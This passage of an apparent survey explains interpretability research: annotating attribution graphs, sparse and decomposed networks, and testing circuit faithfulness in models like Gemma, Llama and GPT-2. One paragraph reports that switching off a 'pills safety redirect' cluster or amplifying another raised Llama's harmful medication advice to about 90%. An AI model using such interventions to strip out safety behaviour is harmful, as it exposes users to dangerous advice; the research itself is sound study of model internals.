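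The last step is to choose which boxes to show. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether their final diagrams are sufficient to explain the model's output, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but dull. Their addition diagrams, for example, omit features that mark the prompt as a maths problem. This is sensible for a figure that aims to explain one mechanism, but it means that readers cannot assume the figure is as complete as the pruned graph.

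*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports two scores for a hand-made diagram of how Gemma 2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The diagram groups 21 features into five supernodes. Its completeness is 0.70, which means that most of the input to the features it shows comes from other features it shows. Its replacement score is only 0.30, because less than a third of the influence on the output travels from the prompt entirely through displayed features.

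### Grouping features by their responses to test prompts

Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher up to two hours. Birardi and Paulo automate this with a method called probe prompting. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes a handful of new prompts about them, with similar sentence structure. For the Dallas prompt, one of these is "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method records where each feature responds most strongly in every prompt, then uses fixed rules to assign the feature a role.

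A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the prompts counts as a detector for that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on words like "is" or "the" just before a meaningful word counts as a "say" feature for the meaningful word. The other two roles cover features that respond to several related words and features that respond diffusely. Features with the same role and name go into the same box.

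The extra prompts can correct a misleading first impression. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in layer 20 peaks on "is" and looks like a detector for that word. On the other prompts it also peaks on "the" and "as", and most strongly on a "the" directly before "capital", so its name under the rules is "Say (capital)".

On the Dallas graph, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight boxes, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. Both scores are higher than those of the hand-made diagram, but the automatic diagram contains about 22 times as many features. The scores also don't measure how well the features are grouped. They depend only on which features are in the diagram, so shuffling the 458 features among the eight boxes would not change either score.

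Birardi and Paulo test the grouping by trying to swap one answer for another. For example, to make the model answer "Austin" to a question about a city in another state, they suppress the features in the boxes for that state and amplify those in the boxes for Texas. They count the swap as a success if the model's continuation contains the first piece of the new answer. As a control, they repeat the swap with the same number of features in each layer, chosen at random from outside the boxes.

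| Task | Pairs tested | Success with labelled boxes | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A second control used the most influential features regardless of label, matching their total influence to that of the boxes. It succeeded on only 4.2% of the capital pairs, so the labels provide information about the features beyond their influence.

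The success rates are best-case figures, because the researchers tried up to seven combinations of boxes and many strengths for each pair and counted the best result. They ran the same kind of search over strengths and sets for the random features, so comparing the two is more informative than the rates themselves. The swaps test the contents of the boxes but not the arrows between them. All four tasks have the same two-step form, so it is unclear whether the rules work for other kinds of prompt.

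The comparison with human-made boxes used only Dallas as the target. With the other 49 states as starting points, the automatic boxes redirected the answer to Austin in 40 cases and the human boxes in 38. The human boxes covered only the Texas side. Nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs by hand, so both versions used automatic boxes for the state to be suppressed.

### Clustering by causes and effects

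*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by what they do in the graph instead of the text they respond to. It works with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each prompt, it gives every neuron two lists of numbers: how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely output tokens.

To compare two neurons, ADAG measures how closely their input lists match and how closely their output lists match. Both similarities run from −1 to 1. It replaces negative values with 0 and takes the harmonic mean:

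2 × (input similarity) × (output similarity) / (input similarity + output similarity)

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, although the ordinary average is 0.5. Two neurons that push the output in opposite directions score 0. ADAG averages each pair's scores over the prompts on which both neurons appear, then divides the neurons into as many clusters as the researchers choose.

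This mostly prevents the sign problem that comes with absolute values. With 64 clusters on questions about state capitals, almost no pair of neurons in the same cluster had completely opposite effects on the output. With k-means, a standard clustering method, 10.3% of pairs did, and the cluster sizes were far more uneven.

ADAG labels the clusters automatically. One language model writes descriptions from the lists of numbers, and another tries to predict the numbers from each description. ADAG keeps the description that gives the most accurate predictions. On eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand, the automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, against 0.78 for a human expert's. For descriptions of a group's effects on the output, the scores were 0.81 and 0.65. The comparison favours the language model, because the best of its 20 attempts was chosen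 using the same score.

Removing whole clusters gives a separate check on the labels, and the results for the Dallas question fit them well. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the cluster labelled "capital city first token", it gave "Texas" 93.4%, as if it had found the state but not gone on to the capital. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

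Most other clusters made little difference. The graph for Dallas includes a cluster labelled "Iowa Cedar Rapids", for instance, but "Austin" still had a probability of 96.1% without it.

The labels are also less stable than they look in a diagram. In ADAG's tables, one cluster appears as "western state capitals" in one place and "Montana capitals" in another, and a second cluster appears as "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one table and "Ohio Oklahoma" in the next. A reader would draw different conclusions from the two names, even though the neurons are the same.

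Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that gets Llama to give harmful advice about taking pills in 28% of its responses. Switching off a cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this rate to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%. Doubling the activations of a cluster that responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%.

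A third cluster has the label "urgent medication reminders", and switching it off reduced harmful advice to zero. The researchers think it actually handles instruction-following in general. An intervention can therefore have the effect a label suggests even when the label is wrong.

### Asking a language model to group the descriptions

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into supernodes, adds the rest in batches of 50, and merges similar groups and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with nearly 600.

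Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated by hand. In one test, a language model read the description of a supernode and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. In the other, the model had to choose the five texts out of ten that activate features in the supernode.

| Grouping | Finding the right feature | Finding the right texts |
|---|---|---|
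| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups have an advantage in the test of finding the right feature, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. A person might group features by their edges, which these descriptions leave out. The test with texts is closer to neutral, and the human and automatic groups do about equally well on it. Two other language models gave similar rankings as judges, so the results don't depend on using GPT-5 mini to judge groups it formed.

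Patel and colleagues also generated graphs for 100 questions about capitals, such as the Dallas one, and checked each graph for a supernode representing the state or country in between. Ninety-seven of the graphs had one. In two of the others, the relevant features were present but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them. In the third, no such feature remained after pruning.

GPT-5 mini's input includes the prompt and the model's most likely answers, so it could in principle produce the name "Texas" from its training rather than from the feature descriptions. Its instructions limit it to names taken from the descriptions, but the results of changing the groups are a better safeguard. As expected, switching the groups off generally lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activations raised it.

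On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that other researchers had already found. The method is badly suited to this task because it relies on ordinary text examples, which also led to the wrong label for the "_6 + _9" feature, and ignores a feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its edges. A group called "numbers" may therefore summarise the descriptions fairly but omit the difference between an input digit, a pair of digits and a sum.

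Leaving out grammar could cause a similar problem. GPT-5 mini is instructed not to form groups for grammatical patterns, to keep the diagram uncluttered. But three of the 15 reference prompts, including "The keys on the cabinet", require a choice between "is" and "are". For these, the discarded features might be the ones that explain the answer.

The low price makes it possible to search for interesting graphs instead of choosing prompts in advance. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had another language model pick out ten for review, two of which they found interesting. In one, Gemma completes "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contains groups for rivers, although the prompt never mentions water, and the model's longer completion was "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the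 model was planning ahead, but this is still a hypothesis based on the labels, and testing it would require interventions.

### What an interactive graph lets a reader inspect

A printed diagram shows a box and its label but not the features inside. In the interactive viewer that Ameisen and colleagues released, a reader can click on a node to see its strongest edges, the texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes. The reader can also select nodes and group them differently, or check in a few clicks whether, for example, the "Michael Jordan" box contains a "synergy" feature.

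Neuronpedia users can also save and share their own supernodes, as the annotator of the 21-feature Dallas diagram did. The accompanying library, circuit-tracer, can run interventions, so a reader who doubts a box can change its features and see how this affects the answer. Birardi and Paulo offer a separate online demonstration in which visitors swap one entity for another and compare the model's answers.

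Even an interactive graph shows only part of the computed circuit. Birardi and Paulo, for example, generated theirs with Neuronpedia's node threshold at 0.8, its edge threshold at 0.85 and a limit of 5,000 features. Readers can't see what these settings removed by zooming in, only by computing the graph again with different settings.

### Checking a diagram against its graph

The first step is to calculate the completeness and replacement scores of the nodes shown in the figure, counting everything else as error. It is important not to rescale the remaining edges. In the earlier example with four edges, suppose the feature is split into two that supply 0.5 and 0.3 of the output's input. Each still gets 0.75 of its own input from the token, so the full graph's replacement score is still 0.6.

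If the figure omits the smaller feature, the score falls to 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. But if someone first rescales the output's remaining inputs to add up to 1, the larger feature's share becomes 0.5 / 0.7. The score is then about 0.54, so the figure seems to have lost almost nothing.

Next, it helps to repeat the pruning at a looser and a stricter threshold. If a box appears at only one setting, the text should not present it as an essential step. A looser threshold can also explain why a feature is missing. In the one capitals graph without a feature for the intermediate place, the model may have skipped that step, or the feature may have fallen just below the cut-off.

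Restoring the omitted edges can also change how a circuit is interpreted. ADAG's main figure for the Dallas question shows only the 50 strongest edges between clusters and hides any cluster left without an edge. The full version has many more clusters, including weak ones for other states. A 5% filter would remove ten edges that each supply 3% of a node's input, even though together they supply 30% of it. Inhibitory edges are worth examining separately, since an edge that suppresses a rival answer can explain an output as well as one that promotes the output directly.

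One can test the arrows by changing all the features in a box and checking whether the later boxes change as drawn. In the local replacement model, this tests whether the diagram matches the graph, while in the original model it also tests whether the graph matches the network, which is harder to establish.

Some of these tests are too easy to pass. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, suppressing one feature is almost certain to weaken the next one along an edge, because the edge weight already measures that direct effect. Effects two or more steps later are more informative. For each intervention, they also chose the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output, so the effect sizes in their figures are closer to a best case than an average.

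Finally, the diagram should do better than random subgraphs with the same number of features in each layer. A subgraph of the most influential features is a tougher comparison, and shuffling features among the boxes tests the grouping. The comparison also depends on which outcome is measured. In three of Birardi and Paulo's four tasks, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did but almost never produced the intended new answer.

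## Networks trained or decomposed to make their circuits easier to draw

Ordinary training gives almost every weight a nonzero value, so a diagram has to leave out many of the network's connections. Researchers can avoid some of this loss by training the network to have few connections, but this lowers its accuracy or takes more computing time. They can also split an ordinary trained network's weights into simpler parts, which gives a readable copy that only approximates the original.

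### Charging for long connections

The order of units within a layer is normally arbitrary, since swapping two units along with all their weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Two units that work closely together can therefore be drawn far apart. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) give each unit a position in space and penalise long connections during training. They call this brain-inspired modular training, because long connections between nerve cells use energy and space in a brain.

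In the two-dimensional version, the units of each layer sit in a row, and neighbouring rows are a fixed distance apart. Training minimises

L_task + λ · Σ d_(u→v) · |w_(u→v)|

where d_(u→v) is the horizontal distance between units u and v plus the distance between their rows, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar term covers the biases. Suppose the rows are 0.1 apart. A weight of 2 then costs 0.2 if its two units are in line with each other, and 1.2 if they are 0.5 apart horizontally.

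Gradient descent can shrink a long connection but cannot move it, so it sometimes leaves useful connections stretched across the diagram. Every 200 training steps, the method therefore takes the units with the largest total weights and swaps each with whichever unit in its layer shortens the wiring most, which changes the diagram without changing the network's outputs.

The penalty also makes line thickness less arbitrary. In the exclusive-or network, rescaling h3 changed its two weights from 0.1 and 0.1 to 10 and 0.001 without affecting the output. If the two connections are equally long, the rescaling raises their penalty about fifty-fold, so training would push the weights back towards 0.1.

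In one experiment, a network with four inputs had to compute two formulas, x2² + sin(πx4) and (x1 + x3)³. The drawing shows two separate modules. One connects x2 and x4 to the first output, and the other connects x1 and x3 to the second, so a reader can see that the two calculations are independent. Liu and colleagues draw every weight as a line, with its thickness scaled relative to the strongest weight in the same layer. They admit that the graphs look sparse only because the eye can't pick out the thinnest lines.

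The network's error on these formulas rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. Error on another formula rose about tenfold, though from a very low level, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

A tidy layout doesn't show how the modules work together. For addition modulo 59, where 58 + 3 gives 2, the drawing has three branches, which Liu and colleagues compare to voters in a majority vote. Removing any one branch cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. If each branch usually gave the right answer on its own, the remaining two would still agree, so it seems more likely that each branch supplies evidence the others lack.

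*Growing Brains* (2023) also found modules when it applied the method to recurrent networks, but all of these networks are small. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for large language models.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) apply a stricter rule to small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The share of weights they keep shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one in 1,000 remains. They also allow only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

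To find the circuit for a task, the researchers train a mask over nodes. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is any nonzero weight between two nodes. The objective is the same as for masks over weights, except that it counts nodes. The researchers mean-ablate the removed nodes, replacing each one's activation with its average over the model's training data. The same mask applies to every prompt and token position, so the circuit is not tied to a single prompt as an attribution graph is.

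Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of some code. They usually look for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. They compared a sparse and a dense model that predict Python code equally well overall. At any loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing a circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the nodes are necessary as well as sufficient.

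Size here means the number of edges, which somewhat favours the sparse model. The mask removes nodes, not individual edges, so in a dense model every negligible weight between two remaining nodes still counts. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) made a similar comparison by counting nodes. The sparse models still had smaller circuits for two tasks about pronouns. For a task about question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

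### Closing a string with nine edges

The clearest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the model first encodes the two kinds of mark in separate residual channels. Two neurons in the first MLP layer then combine these channels, one into a "quote detector" signal, which is positive for either mark, and the other into a "quote type" signal, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

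An attention head in layer 10 then uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the final token is a roughly constant positive number. Suppose the query is 10 and the detector is 1 on the opening mark and 0 on every other token. The attention scores are then 10 and 0 respectively, so nearly all the attention goes to the opening mark. The head copies the type signal to the final token, where a positive value favours a closing double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

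The two neurons and two attention channels described here have 41 edges in total, 32 of which are unnecessary for the task. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in Python code.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict an error the model would make. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single open bracket among 10 tokens. The model should therefore close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. It did so even without pruning, as did dense models of similar ability.

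These are favourable examples. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. They also removed some leftover nodes manually. The bracket diagram leaves out components that have another 1,217 connections to the rest of the model.

### The price of sparse weights

For a model of a given total size, keeping fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the model wider without adding nonzero weights, which leaves fewer connections per unit. Longer training also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

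Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. Even scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable is an unsolved problem.

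### Small circuits that the mask may have created

A mask can create a computation in a sparse model too. Drori tested this with a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

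In another task, the model should continue text such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also produce the right pronoun by using the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and tested the successful circuits on sentences where both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of these right, but many of the circuits got almost none.

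Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori suspects that averages give more faithful circuits, but even the pronoun task then needs about 100 nodes. The experiments show that a circuit can be small, readable and accurate on its task without being the one the model uses, though they don't refute the quotation-mark circuit.

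In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) delete one MLP weight at a time, without choosing a task in advance, and find the tokens whose predictions change most. They then have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passes if it applies to at most half of all tokens, restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%.

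On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable rule. For two models that Drori had trained on simple stories, the figure was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The result favours sparse training, but about nine in ten of the sparse model's nonzero weights still had no reliable rule.

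### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Even a fully understood sparse model is a different network from the dense models people use. Its training imposed a constraint that theirs did not, so it may do the same task in another way. Gao and colleagues report that largely the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict, but two models can have similar difficulties for different reasons. The shared mistake on long nested lists is better evidence that the models work alike, because the researchers predicted it from the sparse circuit. Still, a dense model could average over the context in the same way through quite different connections.

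Gao and colleagues link a sparse model directly to a finished dense one by training the sparse model alongside it. Before each attention and MLP layer, a "bridge" translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training penalises translation errors. It also includes mixed runs, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and penalises differences between their predictions and the dense model's.

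The researchers tried this with four-layer models. For a string that opened with a double quotation mark, they set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, changing a channel that responds to lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

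These results are good evidence that the dense model also represents the type of quotation mark, in a form that affects its output. They don't establish that its circuit has the same nodes and edges, because the bridges match activations at certain points, not the weights in between.

A sparse substitute for the model may not always be necessary. Arora and colleagues found their subject-verb circuits among the neurons of an ordinary dense model. Those circuits are small for a dense model, but still have far too many nodes to read one edge at a time.

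### Splitting trained weights into simpler parts

Parameter decomposition works with a dense model's own weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, and a remainder Δ:

W = Σ_c u_c · v_cᵀ + Δ

Subcomponent c takes the dot product of the incoming activations with v_c and multiplies the output pattern u_c by the resulting number.

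In the exclusive-or network, two subcomponents account for all the weights into the hidden units. One reads x1 + x2 and writes it to both h1 and h2. The other reads x1 and writes a tenth of it to h3. The mask that made the network copy x2 kept the weight from x2 to h1 and deleted the weight from x1 to h1. Masking whole subcomponents can't do this, because both weights belong to the first subcomponent.

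A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the training objective has to favour useful ones. A second network estimates the importance g of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by some number between g and 1. An unimportant subcomponent can therefore take any strength from zero to full, while one with an importance of 1 stays as it is. The objective has five terms:

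L = β₁·L_adversarial + β₂·L_random + β₃·L_importance + β₄·L_frequency + β₅·L_remainder

The adversarial and random terms penalise changes in the model's predictions when these strengths are set adversarially or at random. The importance term keeps the number of subcomponents needed at each token low. The frequency term adds a penalty for subcomponents needed at many tokens, which favours splitting up any with several functions. The last term keeps the remainder small.

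The adversary matters because two subcomponents can cancel each other out. Removing both then leaves the output unchanged, so a simpler test could classify both as unimportant, even though removing only one would change the output.

The paper applies the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 are needed per token. Running the model with only the subcomponents needed for each token raises its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The method does not harm the original model, but the readable version predicts text less well. The paper describes the decomposition as somewhat robust to an adversary that searches for about 20 steps, but not at all robust to one that searches for 160.

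The method used almost the same number of subcomponents when more were available. With transcoders, the other way to get sparse parts, the number of features used grew roughly in line with the number available. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also confirmed, in a toy model of logical operations, that cross-layer transcoders can collapse a chain of several steps, as may have happened with the Copenhagen prompt.

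### Six parts or 150 for one pronoun

After "The princess lost", the four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* draws two graphs of this prediction. The first contains just enough subcomponents to predict "her" when all the others are removed. The subcomponents in the second also had to preserve the prediction when the others were restored randomly or adversarially.

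| Pruning method | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with the others removed | Probability when an adversary restores some of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple removal | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The small graph has two neat paths. One carries information about gender from "princess" through the first MLP layer and the last attention layer to the output. The other responds to the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. The strongest paths in the large graph are nearly the same, and removing one subcomponent of the gender path from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his".

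The six subcomponents therefore do contribute to the answer, but the small graph wrongly implies that the rest don't matter. It even gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does. Some of the omitted parts favour other words and some suppress those words, so restoring the wrong selection ruins the prediction. The large graph shows more accurately what the model needs, but it is much harder to read, and the paper doesn't try to explain all of it. The equivalent graph for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess graph at the same positions in the sentence.

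Neither graph can compute the model's output by itself. Each edge weight is a gradient between two subcomponents' activations, multiplied by the source's activation and importance, so the researchers have to run the model on the prompt to get it. The gradient also reduces a nonlinear interaction to a single number, which may differ on another prompt. The paper therefore distinguishes explaining an attribution graph from explaining a computational graph. The lines in the quotation-mark diagram, by contrast, are the sparse model's actual weights, so a reader can follow the calculation for a new string without measuring the edges again.

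## Whether a drawn circuit reproduces the network's behaviour

A diagram can match its computed circuit exactly and still be wrong about the network. To test for this, researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the output with the full network's. The result depends on what they ablate, what they put in its place and how they score the output.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

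*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", the indirect object. To explain this, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on the prompt but replaced one attention head's contribution to one later part of the model with its contribution on a prompt about three unrelated people. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, they kept that connection in the circuit.

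Their diagram groups 26 of the model's heads into seven classes. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two further classes detect the repetition in another way, and one class lowers the score of the name it attends to. The last class, the backup name movers, mostly matters when the regular ones are missing.

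### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues score a circuit C by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. F(C) is the average over many prompts when C runs with the other heads ablated, and F(M) is the average for the full model. Faithfulness requires a small gap:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The full model's logit difference averages 3.56 and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, so the circuit recovers 87% of it. But the researchers ablated only attention heads and left every MLP layer running, and the model can't do the task at all without the MLP layers after the first. The 87% is therefore the result for the 26 heads plus all the MLP layers, although the diagram shows only the heads.

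Faithfulness also can't detect redundancy. Suppose a network contains two copies of a routine, A and B, and outputs 1 if either works. A alone outputs 1, so it is perfectly faithful, but it leaves out half of what the network uses. The omission shows up only if someone removes A, because the circuit then outputs 0 while the network still outputs 1. Completeness therefore requires a small gap for every set K of the circuit's parts:

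|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

Here C \ K is the circuit without the parts in K. This criterion is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph, which measures where nodes get their input and involves no ablation.

GPT-2 has redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, which is how they discovered the backup heads. The finished circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. However, when they built up K one node at a time to maximise the gap, they found sets with a gap of 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete. Nobody can check every K, since 26 heads alone have 67 million subsets.

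A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower a name's score had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But random removals easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Choosing between the two by faithfulness would have favoured the circuit that leaves out more of the mechanism.

Minimality rules out idle parts. For every part v, there must be some set K for which removing v makes a large difference:

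|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

In the network with two copies, removing A from the circuit {A, B} doesn't change the output, but removing A after B has been removed lowers it from 1 to 0. A therefore counts as necessary. In the name circuit, every head changed the result by at least 1% of the full logit difference for some choice of K, the set of heads removed first. This shows that every head can affect the result, but a head drawn in the diagram may still contribute very little.

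All three criteria could hold even if the labels were wrong, so Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model rules out whichever name appears twice, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, it did so in 0.4%. This supports the label "duplicate token", although the researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit.

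### What takes the place of a removed part

Researchers can remove a part of the network by replacing its value with zero, with its average, or with its value on one other prompt. They call the last method resampling ablation. The choice of method can reverse the conclusion about whether a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour.

Take a made-up network with the output y = ReLU(r + k − 1). Unit r is 1 if the answer is "Mary" and 0 if it is "John", and k is 1 whenever the next word should be a name. Every test prompt calls for a name, so k is always 1 and y equals r. Someone proposes a circuit that contains r but not k:

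| Ablation of k | Value of k | Circuit's output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 on every prompt | Fails |
| Mean | 1 | r | Perfect |
| Resampling | 1 | r | Perfect |

Both verdicts are defensible because they concern different questions. The circuit explains how the network chooses between two names, but not how it predicts that a name comes next. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zero ablation if the task includes predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it doesn't.

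Mean and resampling ablation can also give different results. Suppose k is the absolute value of another unit u, and u is 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest. Mean ablation sets u to 0, a value it never takes on these prompts. This makes k 0, and the circuit fails. Resampling sets u to 1 or −1, so k stays at 1 and the circuit passes. But resampling can bring in information that conflicts with the prompt, such as the position of a name in another sentence.

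For the name circuit, Wang and colleagues used averages over prompts with three different names, computed separately for each sentence template. These averages preserve the grammar but remove information about which name occurs twice. The researchers had tried zero ablation and found the results noisy.

Miller and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known because a program called Tracr had compiled it from written instructions. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". It uses one edge only for the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling preserves this information but zero ablation destroys it, so the "true" circuit includes the edge only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had rated three automatic methods as imperfect on this model because the methods used resampling while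 the answer key assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

### One circuit, many scores

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the name circuit, changing one part of the procedure at a time.

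| Change to the original test | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate removed heads at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage | Higher |

The change from ablating heads to ablating edges matters most for a diagram, because ablating whole heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those the diagram omits. The original 87% is therefore evidence for the heads in the diagram, but not for the arrows between them. Ablating edges at the stated token positions comes closest to testing the circuit as drawn, and its median score was well above 100%. At that score, the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the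 model does, which is a mismatch rather than a better result. The diagram leaves out something that normally weakens this preference.

A small example shows how the last change in the table can matter. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, while averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Neither number shows that the circuit is far off on both prompts. The real circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

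*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposed statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's performance, contains everything critical to the task and is as small as possible. Some of the tests compare the circuit with random ones. For example, if a circuit is more faithful than each of 50 random circuits, that is strong evidence that it is more faithful than 90% of all random circuits, because otherwise the chance of 50 wins in a row would be at most about 0.5%. But such a result only shows that the circuit is better than chance. If random circuits recover almost nothing, one that recovers 20% of the behaviour will pass easily.

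Newer results confirm that the score depends on the test prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched GPT-2 for name circuits containing 5% of the edges, using four different sets of prompts. Each resulting circuit scored higher on sentences that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary…, John…") than on those that mention it second. The circuit found on the second kind of sentence scored −0.12 on that kind and 0.20 on the first. Miller and colleagues had seen the same difference in the hand-made circuit. A caption that gives one faithfulness figure should therefore also state the wording of the prompts.

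### Networks whose circuits are known in advance

The correct circuits in an ordinary network aren't known in advance, so some researchers test their methods on networks with built-in circuits. InterpBench is a collection of small, partly synthetic transformers built this way. The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark standardises tests of how well methods locate circuits and the variables that a network computes.

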